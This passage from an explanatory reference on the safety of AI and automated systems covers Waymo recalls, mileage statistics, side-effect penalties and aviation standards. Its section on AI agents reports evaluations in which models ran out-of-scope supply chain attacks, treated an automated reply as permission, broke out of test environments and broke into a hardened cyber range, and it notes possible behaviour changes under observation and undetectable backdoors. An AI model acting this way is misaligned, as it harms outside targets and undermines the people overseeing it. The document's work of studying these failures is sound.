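NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's explanation, attributes this to an interaction between two parts of the software. One feature, meant to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses, had been in use for some time without causing this behaviour. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. After that change, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as obstructing the bus, and the car moved on to clear the road.

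Waymo recorded the first such event on 22 September and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. But *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had made the changes.

An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up pupils. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and there were no crashes.

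In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew about had happened after the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can illegally pass a school bus without being cited.

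A stopped school bus is a known input, with its own traffic law. The autumn failures are a particular problem for anyone who relies on a list of named conditions, because the cars had been handling one condition safely and stopped doing so after a change elsewhere in the software. Developers therefore have to repeat old tests after every update, including tests that seem unrelated to the change.

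### Floods, roadworks and police officers

Several other Waymo recalls in 2026 concerned conditions that any engineer could have foreseen. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit slowed but did not stop after detecting flood water that it might not be able to cross. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, and was still developing a permanent remedy in May.

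The flood was an abnormal input that the software had detected but handled badly, so a novelty detector would not have helped. Waymo's interim measure reduced the operating domain, which can prevent accidents without making the software better at handling floods.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, Waymo explains that its cars might drive at speed through freeway construction zones, either because they failed to recognise the zone or because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. California's motor-vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November after more such incidents, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. It then issued a recall over closed freeway lanes, although it had no remedy ready, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic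 control*.

A second recall filed on the same day followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The Waymo car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals and puts the recalled fleet at 4,488 cars. The fault may be related to the Tempe failure, in which a change in what the sensors picked up made the software discard information it already had, but there is no published account of the mechanism to confirm this.

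### How many miles are enough?

A single incident can prove that a failure is possible, and incidents after a software update can prove that the update did not fully fix the problem. But measuring how often a system fails requires counting its failures over a known driving distance.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to support a claim that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. They used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, cars with exactly this rate must have no more than a 5% chance of covering n miles without a death:

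(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

This calculation applies the rule of three to miles driven. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance.

The figure assumes no deaths. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, because one or fewer deaths must then be unlikely at the human rate. Estimating the rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, takes much more driving. The typical random error in a count of k deaths is √k, so this precision requires 1.96/√k = 0.2, or about 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles.

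Waymo is the only company among these cases that comes near the first figure. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put Waymo's driverless mileage at 100 million by July 2025, growing by about 2 million miles a week. At that pace, the total would have been about 240 million by the end of November 2026, but the fleet grew considerably in that time, so the true total may already be above 275 million. Passing that number would not be enough, because someone also has to decide which deaths count, for example when another driver causes the crash.

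Less serious crashes provide evidence much sooner because they are more common. Waymo says its vehicles have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Suppose, for illustration, that the robotaxis had 5 such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 60. From random variation alone, the true ratio could be anywhere between about 5 and 37, but even the lower end would be a large improvement.

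The comparison with human drivers is a larger source of uncertainty. It is valid only if the humans drove on similar streets, at similar speeds and in similar weather. People also leave some minor crashes unreported. A company can improve its figures by avoiding difficult conditions, as Waymo did with flooded roads. This makes its service safer but does not show that the software can handle those conditions.

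A crash count also does not show how well the car behaved. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and the company reported minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a school zone at drop-off time. A cautious driver might have been going slowly enough to avoid the child, or might have hit the child harder, but the crash counts the same in either case.

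### Missing incidents and changing software

US companies have to report crashes to NHTSA, but many dangerous events are not crashes. When NHTSA investigated how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, it had two crash reports from this system. It learned of two other cases, in which cars came too close to people in crosswalks, from public reports. Its first investigation of how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses began with a media report.

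Two counts of the same problem can differ. Waymo's recall notice lists 12 citations for passing school buses, while an email from NHTSA to the company mentions 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district. Austin's buses can carry cameras that record passing vehicles, and a city without them would probably find fewer violations. Neither figure is a failure rate, because neither document gives the number of stopped buses the cars met. Nineteen violations would be a rate of nearly 10% in 200 encounters, but less than 0.1% in 20,000.

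Human supervision can also hide failures. Uber's 50,000 trips on the Tempe route are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because operators could take over whenever the software made a mistake. The company's earlier incidents also gave little warning, since another vehicle had hit the Uber car in 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents between September 2016 and the fatal collision.

Accumulated mileage is also limited as evidence because the software keeps changing. Waymo's first 100 million miles came before the August 2025 release that caused the school-bus failures, so they could not reveal the fault. That release was in wide use for about seven weeks before Waymo began replacing it. At 2 million miles a week, that is about 14 million miles, or one-twentieth of what Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires. The school-bus case shows that a company can't simply add up the miles from different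 versions, though restarting the count after every update would be too strict because most of the software stays the same.

### Naming the cause afterwards

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment among the contributing factors. A researcher who studies robustness might instead name the system's unstable classification of the pedestrian. An attentive operator, Volvo's automatic braking and Uber's later software would each probably have prevented the death or made the impact less severe, so which cause an investigator names depends partly on what they want to change. Statistics on how many crashes result from "recognition failures" are affected by the same choice.

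Hindsight also makes unknown inputs look known, because once a report has described a sequence of events, it seems obvious that somebody should have planned for it. Documents and designs from before the accident are better evidence of what developers had considered. Uber trained its operators for people crossing away from crosswalks, and Waymo had a rule for dark traffic lights, so those inputs were known. For Cruise, the description of a person low on the ground comes from a recall notice filed five weeks after the collision, so it doesn't establish whether any engineer had considered the possibility beforehand. Koopman (2024) adds that the external investigations of the collision did not cover safety-engineering recommendations, and that Cruise's mishandling of the aftermath was itself part of the failure.

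## Side effects outside the specification

A side effect is a consequence of a system's operation that its specification neither requires nor mentions. A system can meet all its requirements and still have harmful side effects. After a collision in San Francisco, a Cruise car pulled over to clear the lane, as its designers intended, but it dragged a pedestrian who was underneath it.

### What a passed test leaves open

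Suppose the specification of the runway detector covers how many runways it must find, how many false alarms it may give and how long it may take per image. The trouble arises in four steps:

1. The specification covers a finite list of quantities.
2. A test measures those quantities and compares them with the required values.
3. Two detectors with the same values get the same test result, whatever else they do. One of them might overheat a computer that it shares with the navigation system.
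4. "Nothing else harmful happens" is a claim about everything that is not on the list, so measurements of what is on the list cannot establish it.

If a system could change or leave alone each of 40 features of its surroundings, and the specification covers 10 of them, the other 30 can turn out in 2³⁰ ways, or just over a billion. The test gives the same result for all of them. Adding the computer's temperature to the specification halves the number but still leaves more than 500 million.

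No working system could meet a catch-all requirement that nothing else may change. The detector uses power and warms its computer, and a car wears down its tyres. The requirement would have to forbid only harmful changes, and somebody would then have to decide which changes count as harmful and what to measure.

Testing can still reveal some side effects, because people notice things they were not asked to measure. A test driver will see that the car drenches cyclists when it drives through puddles, even if no requirement mentions puddles. Counting every injury per mile also catches harm from causes nobody listed, but somebody has to choose to count injuries. If a stationary robotaxi delays an ambulance three streets away, the delay probably won't appear in the test driver's notes or the company's crash statistics.

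### Trying to define a pedestrian

A better specification is the obvious remedy but is hard to write, as Delseny and colleagues show with a system that detects pedestrians. The Merriam-Webster dictionary defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. An engineer can write "person" instead, which is closer to what everyone meant but very ambiguous. The dictionary then defines "person" as "human", which hardly helps. Each step replaces a word with a supposedly more basic one that also needs a definition.

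Any definition outside mathematics has this weakness. It is worse in machine learning because the concept in the specification, such as a human, is far removed from the data the system receives, such as an image. In Tempe, Uber's software never classified a woman pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, although she was one by the dictionary definition.

When developers cannot fully describe a task in words, they use examples. For pedestrian detection, they collect photographs, people mark the pedestrians, and the network learns from the marks. Delseny and colleagues conclude that the training data should count as part of the specification, and that in some cases data may be the only way to specify the task.

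Training data can specify more than anybody intended. If nearly all the pedestrians in the photographs are standing on pavements, the network may learn to treat the pavement as part of what makes someone a pedestrian, and then miss people in the road. Nobody wrote that requirement, but the examples support it as well as they support the intended one. According to Delseny and colleagues, identifying the behaviours that training has added, so that engineers can accept or reject them, is an open challenge.

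One way to look for such behaviours is to derive a description from the finished network. *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a set of slides by Brat about NASA's research, describes a program called Prophecy that does this. It infers rules that the network seems to follow, of the form "if this condition holds, the output has that property", and then tries to prove them. A proven rule adds to the specification, but it may be hard to use, because a condition that is simple for a computer to represent may not correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as a pavement.

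### How aviation finds code that nobody asked for

Aviation engineers use the term "unintended function" for behaviour that they cannot trace to any requirement. They have a good method for finding it in ordinary software. Under DO-178C, they link each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Then, in a step called structural coverage analysis, they run tests based on the requirements while a tool records which parts of the code have run.

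Here is a simplified program for displaying an aircraft's speed:

1. If the reading is below 0 or above 500 knots, use the second sensor.
2. Otherwise, display the reading.
3. If the maintenance switch is on, display 100 knots.

Suppose the requirements cover only the first two instructions. Testers try readings of 250 and 900 knots, and the coverage tool shows that the instruction to display the fixed value of 100 never ran. The engineers then investigate whether they forgot a requirement or a test, or whether the instruction is left over from the laboratory, in which case they can delete it.

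The method is valuable here because nobody had to imagine the fault. The tool shows which code the tests have not run, including code that everyone had forgotten. This works because programmers usually put different behaviours in different parts of the code.

Even for ordinary programs, coverage identifies code that the tests never run, but not unwanted behaviour. A line that divides a distance by a time may run in every test and still fail when the time is zero.

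### Why coverage says so little about a network

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree. A single test case can therefore give 100% coverage.

The toy detector's two ReLU units, for example, compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. For the input (0.6, 0.4), the sums are 1 and 0.2, so both units are active and every instruction has run. For (−0.5, 0), both sums are −0.5, so both units are inactive. These two tests put each unit in both of its states, but they don't reveal that the detector outputs "no runway" for (0.65, 0.5).

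A stricter measure could require every *combination* of active and inactive units. The toy detector has at most four combinations, but one ACAS Xu network has about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Coverage is therefore either so easy to reach that engineers learn almost nothing from it, or impossible to reach. Measures between these extremes are possible, and in 2021 Brat listed early work at NASA on a notion of coverage for neural networks.

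Tracing fails for a related reason. The code that runs a network consists of multiplications, additions and comparisons, all of which trace to the requirement to run the network. The behaviour comes from the weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, and people cannot interpret these one by one. Engineers who suspect that the network relies on pavements have no instruction to delete. They can retrain it with more varied photographs, but this may add other behaviours.

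*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer can give a classifier hidden behaviour that no efficient test can detect. Testing alone therefore cannot give a general guarantee to a customer who distrusts the developer. The result doesn't mean that testers will miss accidental side effects, which are not designed to escape detection. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) studies another possible defence, which is to remove hidden behaviour without detecting it first.

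### Innocuity

If engineers cannot find every unrequested behaviour, they can ask for something weaker, namely that whatever is there does no serious harm. This demand is called innocuity. It comes from an initiative of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to reduce the approval of aircraft equipment to three "Overarching Properties". Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains them:

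- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do matches what the people concerned want.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the description requires, under all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description does not require has "no unacceptable impact".

An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment, in which engineers identify the conditions that could harm the aircraft or its occupants and show that the design addresses them. Holloway gives two reasons for needing innocuity instead of forbidding anything that isn't required. Companies reuse existing components that contain functions the new product doesn't need, and design decisions create requirements that didn't exist at the start.

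Both reasons depend on engineers being able to identify separate parts of a system. A neural network has no separate part that they can label "not required", so in practice they have to consider its behaviour instead.

The definition again relies on a list, because the safety assessment covers only the failure conditions that somebody has identified. But a list of harmful outcomes can be much shorter than a list of their causes. The runway detector gives one of two answers, so it can make only two errors, reporting a runway that isn't there or missing one that is. Engineers can work out the worst consequence of each error without knowing whether fog, a smudge or a lorry caused it. They still have to consider effects that don't come from the answer, such as the overheated computer.

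Innocuity can be easier to show than intent or correctness. Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* reports that a study of a neural network used to monitor an aircraft battery established its innocuity, but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness because the data were not representative enough. Engineers could therefore argue that the monitor would do no unacceptable harm, but could not fully show that it would do its job. This result is useful for passengers, but does not establish global robustness.

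The FAA has also used a similar phrase, "unintended behavior", in a different sense. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it means a model's output for any input outside the operating domain, while outputs inside the domain count as intended. A network that misses people in the road on a clear day, inside its domain, would show no unintended behaviour in this sense, even though its reliance on pavements isn't based on any written requirement.

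### Penalising side effects without listing them

Some researchers have tried to train systems to avoid side effects in general. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues illustrated the problem with a robot that has to carry a box across a room. The robot learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that is higher when it does better. A vase stands on the shortest route. If the reward depends only on the box, breaking the vase does not lower the reward, and the robot may well learn to knock the vase over.

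The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but it would not protect the lamps, cables or cat in the same room. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested looking for a general penalty on the robot's impact on its environment. They argued that such a penalty might transfer between tasks, since knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot is moving boxes or cleaning the floor.

Penalising every change would not work, because the robot has to move the box, and it might also learn to stop other people from changing things. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) instead penalises the loss of options. Suppose the robot could bring about 100 arrangements of the room, 60 with the vase intact and 40 with it broken. If it breaks the vase, it can reach only those 40, so it loses 60% of its options and receives a penalty of 0.6.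 The robot receives no penalty for moving a chair if it can easily move it back. The penalty is measured against what the robot could have reached by doing nothing, so it receives none when a person breaks the vase.

Listing every arrangement is impossible in a real room. Attainable utility preservation, a method by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), replaces the arrangements with a few extra goals, which can be random. With one extra goal, and leaving out a scaling factor, the reward for taking action a in situation s is

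R(s, a) − λ |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|.

R is the reward for the task itself. Q(s, a) measures how well the robot could still achieve the extra goal after taking action a, and Q(s, ∅) measures how well it could do so after doing nothing. λ sets how heavily the difference between these two values counts.

Suppose the route through the vase earns 1.0 and the detour 0.7, and that breaking the vase reduces Q from 0.8 to 0.3 while the detour leaves it unchanged. With λ = 0.2, the direct route is worth 1.0 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so the robot breaks the vase. With λ = 1, the direct route is worth 0.5, so the robot takes the detour. The two routes are worth the same at λ = 0.6. Because the formula uses the size of the change in either direction, it also penalises a robot for gaining abilities, for example by picking up the keys to every room in the building.

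The extra goal doesn't have to involve vases. The hope is that most serious side effects change what the robot could achieve in general, so they will also change its ability to achieve even an arbitrary goal.

#### SafeLife

Most early tests of these ideas used tiny, hand-made worlds. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test called SafeLife, a set of computer-generated puzzles on a grid. Patterns of cells grow, move and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life, so a single move can destroy something far away. A player program earns points for a task, such as building certain patterns, and is scored separately on the damage it does to everything else. Programs with ordinary training did well at the tasks but caused large side effects.

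Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). A single randomly generated extra goal was enough for the program to complete its tasks while avoiding many of the side effects, with modest overhead. This is encouraging, since nobody told the program which patterns to protect. But it did not avoid all of them, and damage is very easy to measure in a grid where a computer can inspect every cell.

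#### Objections

These methods need a safe way to do nothing. For a robot in a living room, that is easy: it stands still. A car on a motorway that stops steering will crash, and a penalty for departing from that outcome would discourage the car from preventing it. Designers can choose another comparison, such as a controlled stop, but then they have to specify what a safe stop is in every situation.

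The penalty also measures the size of an effect, not whether anyone minds it. Demolishing a condemned building removes many options, while reading someone's private letters may remove none. Raising λ does not help, because it discourages all large effects, whether harmful or harmless.

I consider the most basic difficulty to be that the penalty depends on how the system represents the world.

Designers no longer have to list the possible side effects, but they still have to choose or train the representation in which the system counts them. The incompleteness is now in that representation instead of the specification. For example, if a robot's software has no concept of a cat, the robot cannot be penalized for taking away a cat's options.

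### AI agents that leave their assigned scope

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps by operating other software. It can affect far more than a runway detector can, so its instructions often include a scope, which states the systems it may touch. People can measure whether an agent stays within its scope.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave OpenAI's models a security task in a simulated environment and recorded how often they completed a supply chain attack (an attack on software that other people rely on) against targets outside their scope. OpenAI had published its own scope test, in which models faced difficult or impossible tasks. It also replayed many of its internal programming tasks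 and counted warnings of serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the exact counts.

| Measurement | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: runs with a complete out-of-scope attack | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| OpenAI: cases in which the model went beyond its authorised target | 0% | 48% |
| OpenAI: serious warnings in 54,218 simulated programming tasks | 34 | 73 |

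Astra, the newer model, did much better than Sol on OpenAI's tests and much worse on AISI's. OpenAI had designed its scope test after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents broke out of a security evaluation. Astra's perfect score on that test is good evidence about failures of that kind, but AISI tested for a different kind. The results are therefore compatible, and they show that a clean result on one type of side effect may reveal little about another.

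AISI switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often the public version of Astra would do this. OpenAI's figure of 48% also comes from Sol without its production safeguards. AISI's main reservation is that a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a simulation, and OpenAI mentions a similar limitation in its safety report on Astra.

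An older model, GPT-5.5, completed no such attacks in AISI's test. How reassuring that is depends on the number of runs. If there were 48, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% by the rule of three, roughly the same as Sol's measured rate.

Unclear instructions explain part of the problem, but probably not all of it. In an earlier AISI evaluation, which OpenAI describes, the instructions named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. The agents also had live internet access so that they could download tools, but nobody had explicitly told them which uses were allowed. Sol took two unsanctioned actions, and AISI identified the gap in the instructions as a possible contributing cause. For the later simulation, AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed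 attacks on simulated internet targets.

Astra often asked for permission before acting, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission is therefore a safeguard only if a person is available to refuse.

AISI concluded that past incidents are a valuable guide to what to test, but that finding kinds of failure no earlier model has shown remains an open technical question. This is the problem of unknown inputs applied to a system's behavior.

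### Limiting what a system can do

Engineers who can't predict every side effect can still limit a system's ability to cause them. An agent that has permission to read a folder but not to change it cannot delete the files, regardless of its training data or instructions. This holds even if nobody understands the model, so it also covers unforeseen behaviour. The runway detector is very tightly limited in this way because it can only choose between two answers.

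OpenAI moved in this direction after the Hugging Face incident. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new requirements for work on Astra and similar models include isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and broader monitoring.

But a barrier is also engineered to a specification, and it can contain mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security evaluations. A configuration error had left a test environment connected to the open internet, while the people running the tests believed it was isolated.

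A barrier that holds against one model may also fail against its successor. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built with strong defences and no deliberate way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it tried to take control of the network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Breaking in was the assigned task, so the result shows the models' ability to do so, not their willingness. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and another configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Even so, testing only with Sol would have made the barrier seem much more secure than it was.

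Limits also make systems less useful. AISI had given its agents internet access for a reason, and an agent that may not change any files cannot fix a program. Often the permission that a system needs for its job also lets it do harm, as in the school-bus failures, which required only permission to drive forward.

In such cases, engineers can still limit how much harm a permitted action can do. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a delivery robot that cannot exceed 4 mph, whatever its software does, carries less than a hundredth of the energy of an equally heavy vehicle at 45 mph. Robotaxi passengers would not accept 4 mph. Keeping the cars off freeways, as Waymo did in November 2026, is a milder limit, but it means the cars no longer provide freeway service.

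## What regulators and standards ask for

To sell a plane with a runway detector, an aircraft maker has to convince an authority that the detector is safe, and the authority decides which evidence to accept. In Europe, that authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Its rules for machine learning and the main technical standards are still in draft, so companies know roughly what they will have to show, but the wording may change.

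In March 2024, EASA published a concept paper setting out its expectations for machine learning that assists people or works with them in a team. The paper lists objectives and, for most of them, suggests "means of compliance", the tests or analyses that the agency expects to accept. EASA may refer to the paper when a company applies for approval, although it is not law.

### Stability and robustness in EASA's concept paper

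EASA distinguishes a model's stability from its robustness in adverse conditions. Stability concerns small fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise, and is close to local robustness. Robustness in adverse conditions concerns snow, fog and inputs unlike the training data, so it covers much of what this reference calls global robustness.

| Objective | What the company has to examine | Suggested evidence |
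|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Stability of the learning algorithm | Analysis of how training reacts to replaced, noisy or mislabelled examples and to different random starting values |
| LM-12 | Stability of the trained model | Tests with expected fluctuations, such as sensor noise, in ordinary, edge and corner cases |
| LM-13 | Robustness of the trained model | Tests in edge and corner cases such as snow and fog, with out-of-distribution inputs and with adversarial inputs; possibly formal methods |
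| IMP-09 | Stability of the model in its final form | The same kinds of test as for LM-12 |
| IMP-10 | Robustness of the model in its final form | Tests in edge and corner cases and with out-of-distribution inputs |

An edge case has one condition near its limit, such as thick fog, while a corner case has several such conditions at once, such as thick fog at night with a dirty lens.

LM-11 concerns training rather than use. Suppose engineers replace 1% of the runway images and retrain the detector. If the new detector misses runways that the old one found, the learning algorithm is unstable, even if sensor noise does not affect either detector's output.

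The two IMP objectives require the tests again because engineers convert a trained model before installing it, for example by rounding its internal numbers. EASA also wants evidence that the conversion has not harmed the model's properties, and expects companies to need special methods for this, such as formal proofs.

LM-12 applies to the whole operating domain. No useful detector can keep its label stable at every possible image, because a small change to an image near the border between two labels can change its label. But the suggested evidence only requires a company to test selected cases. The company could also avoid the border problem by specifying how far the detector's confidence may change.

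Most of the evidence EASA suggests for stability and robustness consists of tests. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy the agency's objectives, because no finite test set can certify correct behaviour over a large input space. That argument would be decisive if EASA required certainty, but its acceptance of tests as evidence suggests that it does not. In 2024, the agency called formal methods promising for objective LM-13 but limited to local evaluations. Verifiers can now go beyond local evaluations for some small networks.

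For adversarial tests, EASA suggests that developers could use an optimisation program to search for harmful inputs, then add them to the training data. This may well improve the model, but the Go programs that lost to newly trained attackers show why a company should also test the retrained model with new attacks.

### Covering the operating domain

Another objective, DM-08, requires test data to cover the whole operating domain and to be complete and representative. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) defines data as complete if they span the combinations of conditions, and as representative if each condition is as common in the data as the domain's description specifies.

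A test set with one image for every combination of airport, weather and time of day would be complete but unrepresentative, because fog at midnight would be as common as sunshine at noon. A random sample of a year's flights would be representative but might contain no fog at midnight.

For the model's performance, objective LM-16 suggests covering all pairs of the parameters that describe the domain. Suppose engineers describe the domain by ten conditions, each with four possible values:

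- There are 4¹⁰ complete combinations, or about a million.
- There are only 720 pairs of values, because engineers can choose two conditions in 45 ways and each choice has 16 pairs.
- Each test covers 45 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover all 720.
- There are 7,680 combinations of three values. Each test covers 120 of them, so 30 tests cover at most 3,600, less than half.

Covering all pairs of conditions is a sensible minimum, but it leaves many corner cases untested. For example, a detector that fails only when the sun is low, the runway is wet and the lens is dirty could still pass.

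For stability, LM-16 requires coverage of the whole domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking each for data and stability. The paper calls this a significant engineering hurdle when there are many conditions. The ten conditions above give about a million boxes, and adding two more with four values each would raise the total to nearly 17 million.

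Even when every box is full, the boxes cover only the conditions that engineers listed. For example, a lorry carrying traffic lights on a motorway in clear weather falls into a box that a car's developers have probably already filled with ordinary motorway scenes.

EASA also relies on this coverage, together with explanations of how the model works, to support confidence that the model has no unintended behaviour. Domain coverage therefore does part of the job that code coverage does for ordinary software. But it determines only which inputs the testers use, not which consequences they record. For example, they could test the detector in every box without noticing that it overheats a shared computer.

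### From the concept paper to rules

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers the same two levels of AI as the concept paper, with supervised and unsupervised learning. Supervised learning uses labelled examples, as the runway detector does, and unsupervised learning looks for patterns in unlabelled data.

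EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base this rulemaking on the 2024 concept paper, so the objectives in that paper are a reasonable guide to what companies will face. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the amount of assurance will depend on how much authority the AI has and how much a failure could affect safety.

The comment period on the proposal ended in March 2026. On 10 September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

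EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly recorded knowledge. It also extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be far away or absent. Unknown inputs are a greater problem there because there may be nobody who can take over.

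The personal blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby.vercel.app, 2026) describes the opening chapters of the new version. According to the post, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system, and aims to limit and manage the remaining uncertainty. Companies could also use "shadow operations" to collect real-world data, which might reveal some unknown inputs before pilots depend on the system.

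In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA suggested questions that aviation authorities could put to companies. One is whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions", which leaves out unknown conditions. Another is how the company will detect and manage unexpected behaviour after deployment. Evidence about unknown inputs would then come largely from monitoring the system in service.

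### The joint aviation standard

Regulators often leave technical detail to industry standards. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are jointly writing one for machine learning in aviation, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983.

The standard is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324*, a slide deck from August 2025, gave June 2026 as the target publication date. EUROCAE's working-group page, *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026. This looks like a delay rather than a contradiction, because the slides report about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and list the schedule as subject to change. A companion report with worked examples has been delayed longer, from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027.

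The first edition will cover only supervised learning, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. Aviation engineers assign each function a development assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The draft excludes the two most critical levels, A and B. If missing a runway could cause a crash, the detector would need one of those levels, and its developers could not use this edition.

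SAE International and EUROCAE say their approach is based on performance at agreed thresholds, and promise a systematic way to limit unintended behaviour at the level of the whole system. The draft's ban on critical functions is probably its most dependable protection against unknown inputs, because it limits the harm from a failure even if nobody foresaw the cause. Information security is outside the draft's scope, and EUROCAE plans a separate report on it, which will presumably cover deliberate attacks.

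*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) criticises both the draft standard and EASA's proposed rules for setting no criterion of structural completeness for the document that governs an AI system. This omission matters for side effects because such a criterion could make engineers search systematically for missing requirements and record what they considered, although it could not guarantee a complete list.

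### ISO/IEC 24029

The ISO/IEC 24029 series applies to neural networks in any industry. Part 1 is an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods, part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, and part 3 will cover statistical ones. The draft of part 3, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, is dated 8 December 2025.

The draft defines stability as the ability to "produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input". This is local robustness with a named kind of perturbation in place of the radius δ. The perturbation, such as rotating an image, need not be small. The draft uses "sensitivity" for the version that lets the output change within a limit, like the tolerance ε.

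Developers first describe the system's domain and the perturbations it should withstand. They then set and justify a threshold, and test the perturbations separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations. After installation, they should check whether a change in arithmetic has affected the results, and they have to repeat the assessment regularly while the system is in use.

The main tests differ in what they compare with the threshold:

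- **Loss of performance.** If the detector's accuracy falls from 99% in clear weather to 96% in fog, the loss is three percentage points.
- **Share of failed tests.** If random typing errors change 20 of a language system's 1,000 answers, the share is 2%.
- **Probability of a violation.** Testers use sampling to estimate how likely a perturbation is to break the required property.

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 sets no numerical thresholds, so companies choose their own. A loss of three points in fog would pass under a limit of five but fail under a limit of two. This is defensible for a standard that has to suit both spam filters and aircraft, but a buyer would learn little from "passed ISO/IEC 24029-3" without also knowing the domain, the perturbations and the threshold.

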